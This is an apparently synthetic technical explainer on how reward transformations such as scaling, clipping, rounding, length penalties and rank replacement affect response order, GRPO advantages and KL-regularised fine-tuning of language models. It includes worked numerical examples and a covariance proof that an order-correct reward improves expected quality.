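# Preserving the Order of Responses When Transforming Rewards for Language Model Fine-Tuning

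## How rewards rank responses and train a language model

A language model takes a prompt and assigns a probability to every possible response. After training the model on large amounts of text, developers usually fine-tune it with rewards. They sample responses, give each one a numerical reward, and adjust the model so that responses with high rewards become more likely. In this setting, researchers call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

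The rewards for one prompt rank its responses from best to worst. Engineers often apply a reward transformation before training, such as rescaling the rewards, capping them, widening the gaps between them or subtracting a penalty for length. Some transformations keep the order of the responses, but others reverse part of it, and training can then favour a response that the original reward ranked lower.

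### From comparisons to scores

For some tasks a program can compute the reward. For a mathematics problem, it returns 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. No such check exists for a poem or a piece of advice, so developers collect comparisons. An annotator, who may be a person or another AI model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In *Lecture 8* of a course on fine-tuning, Lambert explains that developers use this format because people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one.

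A comparison only tells developers which response won. To get a number for each response, they train a reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams. It gives each response $a$ a positive strength $p_a$ and sets the probability that $a$ beats $b$ to $p_a/(p_a+p_b)$. Writing each strength as $p_a = e^{r(a)}$ turns this into

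$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}} = \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under this formula.

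Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain that the formula assumes every response has a fixed quality. Each annotator perceives that quality plus a personal bias, and picks the response that looks better. The randomness comes entirely from the biases, and the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavy tails. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model, which has a slightly different S-curve. In both models, the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores.

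In reward-model training, a given response typically appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to infer most scores from those of similar texts. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons. Giving each response a single score also ranks all the responses in one order. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can represent their choices. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this limitation along with the model's inability to express a tie.

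The scores are a proxy for the true reward, the quality that the comparisons are supposed to reflect, which nobody observes directly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as the share of response pairs that it ranks the same way as the true reward. Accuracy therefore depends only on how the scores order the responses, not on the size of the gaps between scores.

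### Only differences within a prompt count

Suppose someone adds a constant $C(x)$ to the score of every response to prompt $x$, with a different constant for each prompt if they like. The Bradley-Terry probability becomes

$$\sigma\big([r(x,a)+C(x)]-[r(x,b)+C(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big).$$

The constant $C(x)$ cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so no number of such comparisons can determine its value. A score of 5 therefore has no meaning by itself, and a score of 5 on one prompt against 3 on another does not show that the first response is better. On the same prompt, under the formula, a response scoring 5 beats one scoring 3 about 88% of the time.

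Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that any non-linear transformation of the scores is sensitive to their arbitrary constant. For example, the sigmoid turns scores of 0 and 1 for two responses into 0.50 and 0.73, a gap of 0.23. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the preferences they encode, but the sigmoid then gives 0.993 and 0.998. The order stays the same, while the gap shrinks to about 0.004. Wang and colleagues remove the constant by subtracting the score of a chosen reference response to the same prompt before they apply the transformation.

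### The training objective and its ideal solution

Take as a running example a prompt with only four possible responses. The reference policy is the model as it stood before reward-based fine-tuning.

| Response | Probability under the reference policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The rewards lie on a scale from 0 to 1. Theoretical work often assumes a bounded range like this, although raw Bradley-Terry scores have no upper or lower limit. The reference policy produces the worst response most often and the best one least often. Its expected reward, the average weighted by probability, is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44.

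If expected reward were all that counted, the best policy would give response A every time. Developers usually do not want to push that far. The reward model is only trustworthy on text that resembles its training data, and a model that has collapsed onto one answer has lost its variety. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

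The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The positive number β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence. Training averages the objective over many prompts, but the optimization problem can be solved separately for each prompt.

The best possible policy has an exact formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the full derivation, which their method uses to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Define a candidate policy

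$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ simply makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective and collecting terms gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum.

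The ideal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then renormalises. With β = 0.5, the running example moves from (0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40) to about (0.23, 0.25, 0.30, 0.22), and the expected reward rises from 0.44 to 0.55. The reward order determines which responses gain most relative to their reference probabilities, so A's probability more than doubles and D's falls by almost half. The order does not determine which response ends up most likely, and C is still more likely than A and B, despite their higher rewards, because it started with a larger share.

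Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the ideal policy, because it multiplies every term in the formula by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by $Z$. Scaling the rewards does change the ideal policy. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) note in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that the solution depends on the reward and β only through their ratio. Cutting β from 0.5 to 0.1 therefore has the same effect on the ideal policy as multiplying every reward by 5, and in the example either change raises the probability of A to about 86%.

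### Learning from sampled responses

Nobody can compute π\* for a real language model, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible text. Developers approximate it with policy gradient methods, which sample responses from the current policy and score them. For each response, the method computes the direction of change in the model's parameters that makes the response more likely, then takes a step in that direction with a size proportional to the response's score. It then samples new responses and repeats.

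Training on the raw scores is noisy. All four rewards in the example are positive, so each update pushes up the probability of whichever response was sampled, even D. Over many samples, better responses still gain probability at the expense of worse ones, because their pushes are larger and probabilities must add up to 1, but this is slow. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the average reward for the prompt. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows that a baseline that does not depend on the response reduces the noise without changing the average update. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

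Older methods trained a second large model to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, replaced it with something cheaper, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The method samples a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 of them in that paper, and uses the group's own average as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread:

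$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}.$$

Every token (word or piece of a word) in a response receives that response's advantage. The paper argues that this advantage suits reward models well because they are also trained on comparisons between answers to the same question.

Suppose the group contains A, B, C and D once each. The mean reward is 0.55, and the squared deviations from it average 0.0625, so the standard deviation is 0.25.

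| Response | Reward | Reward minus group mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.35 | −1.4 |

These figures follow the convention in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), which divides the sum of squared deviations by the group size. The training code behind *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size. That would shrink the four advantages to about 1.2, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.2 but keep their order and signs.

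The group mean of 0.55 is higher than the expected reward of 0.44 because the policy would produce D four times as often as A, whereas this group contains one of each. C's reward is above the policy's average but below this group's, so training on this group makes C less likely. In a group of B, C, D and D, the mean would be 0.375 and C would have an advantage of about 0.7. Changing another response's reward can also change C's advantage. Lowering D's reward from 0.2 to 0 in the original group reduces the mean to 0.5 and takes C's advantage from −0.2 to zero, although neither C's reward nor the ranking has changed.

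GRPO also treats scale differently from the ideal solution. Multiplying all four rewards by 5 also multiplies the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, so the advantages stay the same. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips this division, so scale does affect its advantages. Lambert describes the choice as a trade-off, since dividing gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses score alike, including hard ones where only a few samples succeed.

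The KL penalty is optional in practice. *DeepSeekMath* kept it, with β at 0.04, but *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many GRPO implementations set β to zero. The formula for π\* then no longer describes the target. The objective alone would put all the probability on the highest-reward response, and how close the model gets to that depends on when training stops.

### Why engineers alter rewards

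One reason to transform rewards is that the raw scores can be too close together. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that trains a language model while it searches for solutions to open mathematical problems. On one problem, the useful scores all fell between about 0.90 and 0.96, which was too narrow a range to separate good attempts from mediocre ones. The system maps such a range onto 0 to 1, raises the result to a power that favours the top end, and multiplies by 3. GRPO's normalisation would cancel a purely linear rescaling, but not the effect of the power.

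One outlying reward can also dominate an update. To limit this, *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?* (2025) multiplies rewards by a factor that encourages exploration, then clips the result to between −3 and 3. To speed up training, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, spread the rewards in a group further apart while keeping the expected reward and the ranking fixed.

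Reward models tend to give longer answers higher scores, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a length penalty during training, among other remedies. Even a tiny penalty can matter. In *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, which aims to shorten reasoning, the largest change to a raw reward was about 0.01. But if four correct responses all earn 1 and one of them loses 0.01, GRPO divides by a very small standard deviation and gives that response an advantage of about −1.7, a stronger push downward than D receives in the running example.

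Developers often have several goals, such as making answers both helpful and harmless, and use a separate reward model for each. Training needs a single number, so they combine the scores. If they simply add the scores, a very high score on one goal can make up for a poor score on another. Wang and colleagues transform each reward before adding, partly to prevent this.

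## What it means for a transformation to preserve order

Write $r$ for the original reward and $\tilde r$ for the adjusted one. A transformation has strict order preservation if, for every pair of responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt,

$$r(a)>r(b)\;\Rightarrow\;\tilde r(a)>\tilde r(b).$$

It has weak order preservation if

$$r(a)>r(b)\;\Rightarrow\;\tilde r(a)\ge\tilde r(b).$$

A weakly order-preserving transformation never reverses the order of two rewards, but it can make different rewards equal. Giving every response a reward of 0 is weakly order-preserving, although it leaves nothing to learn from. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the strict condition to relate a learned reward to the true reward, and calls a reward that meets it "rank-preserving".

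Both conditions apply only to pairs whose original rewards differ, so a transformation may break ties and still satisfy them. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) does this by adding a small correction to a pass/fail score, based on each response's rank in its group, so that two correct answers of different quality no longer tie. As long as the corrections of any two responses differ by less than 1, every correct answer still scores above every wrong one.

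### Rules that depend on more than the reward

If the adjusted reward is a function of the original reward alone, $\tilde r=f(r)$, the shape of $f$ determines whether order is preserved. A strictly increasing function preserves strict order, and one that is flat in places but never decreases preserves weak order. Squaring preserves neither when rewards can be negative, since it turns −2 and 1 into 4 and 1.

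Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, use a power function to widen the gaps between rewards, some of which are negative. They centre and scale the rewards in each group, then replace each result $z$ with $\text{sign}(z)\,|z|^{\gamma}$, where γ is 1.5 in their main experiments. Because the formula keeps the sign of $z$, the function is strictly increasing everywhere.

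The guarantee disappears once the adjusted reward depends on something else, such as the response's length. Suppose a penalty subtracts λ for every token, and response $a$ has the higher reward. The penalty reverses the pair exactly when

$$\lambda\,(L_a-L_b) > r(a)-r(b),$$

where $L$ is the length in tokens. In the running example, let A have 500 tokens and B have 100. With λ = 0.0005, their rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.65 and 0.55, and A stays ahead. With λ = 0.001 they become 0.4 and 0.5, and B overtakes it. Whether such a rule preserves order therefore depends on the responses as well as on the formula. A rule that sets the reward to zero whenever a response breaks the required format carries the same risk, because it can put an excellent answer below a poor one.

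Limiting the size of the added term restores the guarantee that order is preserved. Cui and colleagues prove that every pair of responses keeps its order if noise moves each reward by at most η and the smallest non-zero gap between rewards in the group exceeds 2η. Their result concerns errors in a reward model's scores, but the same argument applies to a deliberate penalty. For example, a penalty that changes each reward by at most 0.01 cannot push a correct answer with a reward of 1 below a wrong answer with a reward of 0.

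Combining rewards can also change the order of responses, even if each reward first goes through a strictly increasing function. Wang and colleagues (2024) compare two responses that a developer wants to be both helpful and harmless. The first beats a reference answer with probability 0.9 on each goal, and the second does so with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. If the developer adds the raw Bradley-Terry scores, measured from the reference answer, both responses total 4.39. If the developer takes the logarithm of the sigmoid of each score before adding, the first response, which is more balanced, scores clearly higher.

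Raising the 0.45 to 0.46 turns this broken tie into a reversal. The raw sum is then higher for the lopsided response, at 4.43 against 4.39, but the transformed sum is still higher for the balanced one, at −0.21 against −0.79. The order of the totals reverses even though each transformation preserves the order of the reward it acts on.

### Within a group, within a prompt, across prompts

A transformation can preserve order among the responses in one sampled group without preserving it among all possible responses to the prompt. GRPO's advantage is an example, because the mean and standard deviation it uses change from group to group. In the running example, C gets a larger positive advantage in the group B, C, D, D than B gets in the group A, B, C, D, although B has the higher reward.

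*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2024) defines a transformation that covers all responses to a prompt. It replaces each response's reward with the probability that the response beats a random one from the reference policy, counting a tie as half a win. In the running example, D can only tie with another D, which happens 40% of the time, so its new reward is 0.2. C beats D 40% of the time and ties with another C 30% of the time, so its new reward is 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55. B gets 0.8 and A gets 0.95.

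For a real model, they estimate this probability from a fixed set of sampled responses, 100 per prompt in their experiments. Their error bound implies that, with 95% probability, all the estimates for a prompt are within about 0.14 of the exact values. These errors can create ties, because two responses get the same estimate when no sampled reward falls between theirs. But they cannot reverse the order of two responses, because every response is compared with the same 100 samples, and the higher reward exceeds at least as many of the sampled rewards as the lower one does.

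Order across prompts is often not worth preserving. Bradley-Terry scores contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so subtracting a reference answer's score may reorder responses to different prompts without losing any information. When a transformation has a fixed threshold, however, the constant can erase the order of responses to the same prompt. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests a ceiling that replaces any reward above 5 with 5. Two responses to one prompt that score 2 and 4 would keep their scores, but if the prompt's constant were 5 higher, they would score 7 and 9 and the ceiling would reduce both to 5.

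When rewards come from a program that checks answers, however, their order across prompts does carry information, because a 1 means a correct answer on any prompt.

### Order, margins and the sign of the advantage

A transformation can preserve the order of two responses while drastically changing the margin between them, which is the size of the difference between their rewards. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists order preservation and margin awareness as separate requirements for a good reward. Order preservation is the strict condition above, applied to the preferences between responses to the same input. Margin awareness requires reward differences to be proportional to differences in quality.

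Two rewards agree on relative margins if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant:

$$\tilde r(a)=c\,r(a)+d,\qquad c>0.$$

This is a much stronger condition than having the same order, because it also keeps the ratio between any two gaps, which other order-preserving transformations generally change. For example, if three responses have rewards 0, 0.6 and 1, the lower gap is 1.5 times the upper one. Cubing the rewards gives 0, 0.216 and 1, which keeps the order but makes the lower gap only about 0.28 times the upper one.

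Sun and colleagues point out that a developer who only wants to select the best of several responses needs the reward only up to a monotonic transformation, because the order of the responses is enough to identify the best one. Some evaluations also test the margins between scores. For questions with several right answers, *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, checks whether every right answer scores above every wrong one and whether the margin between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

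Order also does not determine which responses training reinforces. The advantage compares each reward with the group's mean, and a transformation can move that mean past a response without reversing any pair. Cubing does this to the middle response:

| | Lowest | Middle | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.533 |
| GRPO advantage | −1.30 | 0.16 | 1.14 | 0 |
| Cubed reward | 0 | 0.216 | 1 | 0.405 |
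| GRPO advantage after cubing | −0.94 | −0.44 | 1.38 | 0 |

Before cubing, training makes the middle response more likely. Afterwards it makes the same response less likely, although the ranking is identical.

After a strictly order-preserving transformation, the highest reward is always above the mean and the lowest always below it, unless all the rewards are equal. The reinforced responses, those with rewards above the mean, are therefore always the ones at the top of the ranking, and the transformation affects only how many there are.

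Centring the rewards before applying a power does not prevent these sign changes. In a group with rewards 0, 0, 0.34 and 1, the third response is just above the mean and has an advantage of about 0.01. The signed power of Cui and colleagues, with γ = 1.5, stretches the top reward so much that the mean moves above the third response, and that response's advantage falls to about −0.13.

### Common transformations compared

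The table below applies six transformations to the running example, whose rewards are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. For the length penalty, A has 500 tokens, C has 200, and B and D have 100 each. The replacement by rank follows *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026), which gives the best response in a group an advantage of 2, the worst −2, and the others evenly spaced values in between. The last four columns state what each transformation guarantees for any set of rewards.

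| Transformation | New values for A, B, C, D | Strict order | Weak order | Relative margins | Advantage signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 5 | 4.5, 3, 2.5, 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sigmoid | 0.71, 0.65, 0.62, 0.55 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Clip at a ceiling of 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.5, 0.2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Round to pass (0.5 or more) or fail | 1, 1, 1, 0 | No | Yes | No | No |
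| Replace by rank | 2, 0.67, −0.67, −2 | Within the group | Within the group | No | No |
| Subtract 0.001 per token | 0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | No | No | No | No |

Clipping creates a tie when two different rewards lie beyond the same limit, as the rewards of A and B do with the ceiling of 0.55. Fu and colleagues also tested a version that clips rewards to within one standard deviation of a running mean. With this group's mean and standard deviation, the limits would be 0.3 and 0.8, and the rewards would become 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. There would be no tie, because only one response lies beyond each limit.

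Rounding creates more ties because it maps rewards to only a few values. With pass/fail rewards, a group of any size has at most two distinct rewards. Yang and colleagues' optimised adjustment is only slightly less coarse, since it can leave a whole group with just three.

Ties can also change the sign of an advantage. C starts below the group mean of 0.55, but the ceiling lowers the mean to 0.45, which puts C above it, so training reinforces C. Rounding also puts C above the mean, since C passes and the mean becomes 0.75.

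### Accuracy and ties

For one prompt, Razin and colleagues write the accuracy of a reward as

$$\text{acc}(r)=\mathbb{E}_{\{a,b\}}\Big[\mathbf 1\big[\text{sign}(r(a)-r(b))=\text{sign}(r_{\text{true}}(a)-r_{\text{true}}(b))\big]\Big].$$

The expectation is an average over pairs of responses, and the bracket equals 1 when the two signs agree and 0 otherwise. The sign function returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. If two responses truly differ in quality but have equal rewards, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1 or −1, so the pair counts as an error.

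A strictly increasing function of the reward leaves every sign unchanged, including the zeros, so accuracy doesn't change either. A transformation that is only weakly order-preserving can lower accuracy. Suppose the running example's rewards rank the four responses exactly as the true reward does, so that accuracy is 100% over the six possible pairs. The ceiling ties A with B, which reduces accuracy to five pairs out of six, or 83%. Rounding to pass or fail ties A, B and C, which turns three pairs into errors and reduces accuracy to 50%. A constant reward would have an accuracy of zero, the same as a reward that ranked every pair backwards.

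That last comparison shows a weakness of accuracy as a guide to training. Accuracy penalises a tie as much as a reversal, although a tie only removes information about a pair and a reversal gives wrong information. Creating a tie can even raise accuracy if the two responses are truly equal in quality.

### Measuring partial preservation

The simplest measure of how much a transformation changes the order is the share of pairs it reverses. The length penalty in the table reverses only A and B, so the share is one in six. Kendall's tau, introduced in 1938, is a similar measure that ranges from −1 to 1. Tau is the number of pairs kept in the same order minus the number reversed, divided by the total number of pairs. For the length penalty, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

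Without ties, as *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) derives, tau equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. Ties complicate the picture. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) explains that the original formula, now called tau-a, can understate agreement when some items tie. The usual correction is tau-b:

$$\tau_b=\frac{S-R}{\sqrt{N-T}\,\sqrt{N-\tilde T}}.$$

Here $S$ is the number of pairs in the same order, $R$ the number of reversed pairs and $N$ the number of all pairs, while $T$ and $\tilde T$ count the tied pairs in the original and the adjusted ranking. For three of the transformations above, still supposing that the original ranking is the true one, the measures are:

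| Transformation | Reversed pairs | New ties | Accuracy | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip at 0.55 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 83% | 0.91 |
| Round to pass or fail | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 50% | 0.71 |
| Subtract 0.001 per token | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 83% | 0.67 |

Accuracy puts clipping level with the length penalty, although only the penalty reverses a pair. Tau-b separates them.

Researchers also use tau-b to evaluate the models that supply rewards. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) uses it to score 22 models on how well they rank responses by whether they follow instructions. Gemini-3-Flash, a general language model, averaged 0.513, and the dedicated reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.133. If there were no ties, those scores would mean that the models put about 76% and 57% of pairs in the right order.

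Tau-b can also be nearly the same for metrics that make very different errors, as *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) shows with an example from machine translation. Human raters score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One automatic metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which reverses a single pair. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which reverses no pairs but gives different scores to the four translations that the raters considered equal. Tau-b is 0.78 for the first metric and 0.77 for the second. An accuracy that gives credit for correct ties, as the definition of Razin and colleagues does, is 93% for the first and 60% for the second, even though only the second is strictly order-preserving.

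Tau-b is also undefined when all the scores in a group are equal, and in practice evaluators leave such groups out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues sorted one metric's scores into a few equal-width buckets, which tied many of the translations that were hardest to tell apart. The metric's average tau-b rose sharply because many of the difficult groups were now left out of the average.

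## Why a reward with the right order improves the model

The case for preserving order rests on four claims:

1. When annotators compare two responses, the truly better one wins more than half the time.
2. A reward model trained on enough of these comparisons ranks responses as the true reward does.
3. A strictly order-preserving transformation keeps that ranking.
4. Training on any reward with the right ranking makes the model's responses better on average.

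The claim about transformations is true by definition. The claim about annotators is an assumption built into the Bradley-Terry formula. The other two are theorems that Nishimori and colleagues prove under certain conditions.

### How comparisons reveal the order

Nishimori and colleagues treat reward modelling as classification, in which the reward model predicts the winner of each comparison and a loss function penalises wrong predictions. They show that if the loss is "classification-calibrated", meaning that minimising it always puts the more likely winner ahead, then the reward with the lowest expected loss ranks every pair correctly.

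Many common losses meet this condition, but they differ in what else they recover. The logistic loss, which developers use to fit the Bradley-Terry model, also recovers each response's probability of winning, which determines the margins. The hinge loss stops penalising a pair once the winner leads by a fixed amount, so it recovers only the order. The losses that the paper recommends for data with many wrong labels also recover only the order.

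The theorem requires every pair of responses to have some chance of appearing in the data. It also assumes unlimited data, and according to the paper, the guarantee does not fully extend to a finite dataset.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem about training covers one prompt with a finite set of responses. It assumes that the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability and that at least two responses differ in true reward. If a reward $r$ correctly ranks every pair of responses whose true rewards differ, then the ideal policy $\pi^*$ has a higher expected true reward than the reference policy for every value of β.

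Nishimori and colleagues prove this by sorting the responses into groups of equal true reward and showing that every group that gains probability ranks above every group that loses it. A shorter proof uses covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Their paper uses this method for a related result about training without a reward model, but it also works here.

Write $w(y)=e^{r(y)/\beta}$ for the factor by which the ideal policy multiplies each reference probability before normalising. The normalising constant $Z$ is the average of $w$ under the reference policy, so

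$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r_{\text{true}}]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r_{\text{true}}\,w]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}.$$

Subtracting the reference policy's expected true reward gives the gain:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r_{\text{true}}]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r_{\text{true}}]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r_{\text{true}}\,w]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r_{\text{true}}]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}=\frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(r_{\text{true}},w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}.$$

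The denominator is positive, so the sign of the gain is the sign of the covariance. A standard identity rewrites the covariance as a sum that counts each pair of responses once:

$$\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(r_{\text{true}},w)=\sum_{\{a,b\}}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\,\big[r_{\text{true}}(a)-r_{\text{true}}(b)\big]\big[w(a)-w(b)\big].$$

We can check this by drawing two responses independently, multiplying the difference in their true rewards by the difference in their factors, and averaging the result. Expanding the product shows that this average is twice the covariance, and the average counts each pair of responses twice, once in each order.

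For any pair in which $a$ is truly better than $b$, the first bracket is positive. The reward ranks the pair correctly, so $r(a)>r(b)$, and since $w$ increases with $r$, the second bracket is positive too. If the two responses are equally good, the first bracket is zero. No term is negative, and at least one is positive because two responses with nonzero probability differ in true reward. The covariance is therefore positive, which proves the theorem.

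In the running example, with the true rewards and β = 0.5, the factors for A, B, C and D are 6.05, 3.32, 2.72 and 1.49. Their average under the reference policy is 2.68.

| Pair | Product of reference probabilities | Difference in true reward | Difference in factor | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.02 | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0.016 |
| A, C | 0.03 | 0.4 | 3.33 | 0.040 |
| A, D | 0.04 | 0.7 | 4.56 | 0.128 |
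| B, C | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.004 |
| B, D | 0.08 | 0.4 | 1.83 | 0.059 |
| C, D | 0.12 | 0.3 | 1.23 | 0.044 |

The terms sum to about 0.29. Dividing by 2.68 gives a gain of 0.108, which matches the earlier rise from 0.44 to about 0.55.

### What the sum says about ties and reversals

If a transformation ties two responses, their factors are equal and their term becomes zero. The gain is still positive as long as at least one pair with different true rewards stays separated, so weak order preservation is enough in that case. The ceiling of 0.55 from the previous section ties A with B, and the ideal policy under the capped reward has an expected true reward of 0.50.

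The correct order is also not necessary for improvement. The penalty of 0.001 per token puts B above A, so the term for this pair is −0.003. The other five terms add up to 0.108, so the total is still positive and the expected true reward again rises to about 0.50. A reversal does harm in proportion to how often the reference policy produces both responses, how much they differ in quality and how much their factors differ under the wrong rewards.

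The proof uses only the order of the true reward, so it also covers any nondecreasing function of that reward. One such function is 1 for responses above a quality threshold and 0 for the rest. The theorem therefore implies that training never lowers the chance that a response exceeds any given threshold. In the example, the chance of a response worth at least 0.6 rises from 30% to 47%. Gans (2026), an economist, studies the same exponential reweighting in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. He also finds that it raises quality when the reward is well specified, and warns that it can amplify the error when the reward is not.

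### Order consistency as a goal for reward models

If order is enough, a reward model does not need to get the margins right. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) make this the central claim of *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their 2024 paper. They require only that the learned reward be a strictly increasing function of the true reward, both within and across prompts, and argue that the choice of function "won't affect optimization results". This is correct for selecting the best of several samples. In KL-regularised training, the function can change the ideal policy, although the theorem above still guarantees an improvement.

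Because annotators make mistakes, a developer can measure how often the reward model agrees with them, but not how often it agrees with the true order. Sun and colleagues assume that mistakes are more common when two responses are close in quality, and derive a lower bound on how often the model agrees with the true order. The bound is loose. If the reward model matches 99.75% of the annotators' choices, and the annotators are at least 97.3% accurate on 95% of the pairs, the bound guarantees only that the model ranks at least 70% of pairs correctly.

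The theory suggests a simpler way to train a reward model. A developer can label each response as a winner or a loser and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from that response alone, instead of modelling the difference between two scores. The classifier's raw score serves as the reward. This method works with standard tools such as gradient-boosted decision trees, which do not fit the paired structure of the Bradley-Terry model.

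Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs. They used three open models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA 3 8B), each with and without prior fine-tuning, and two datasets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Existing reward models served as the true reward and labelled the comparisons, with simulated error rates from 5% to 38%. The number of comparisons ranged from 5,000 to 40,000. To test each learned reward, they used it to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, then measured the true reward of the chosen response.

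The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models, and their performance fell less as the error rate rose, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. In another experiment, comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models than the usual comparisons within one prompt. The benefit was largest when the two responses to a prompt were similar in quality, which is when annotators are most likely to misjudge them.

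These results show that a reward model can rank responses well without the Bradley-Terry formula. They cannot show whether two rewards with the same order but different margins train equally good models, because picking the best of 500 responses depends only on their order. Sun and colleagues chose this test partly because fine-tuning a separate language model for each of the 12,000 setups would have taken too much compute.

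### Picking the best of n samples

In best-of-n selection, a developer leaves the model unchanged, samples $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the probability of each outcome when no two responses have the same reward. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that one sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than $y$ only if all $n$ samples do, which has probability $F(y)^n$. Subtracting the cases in which all of them score strictly lower leaves

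$$\pi^{(n)}(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n.$$

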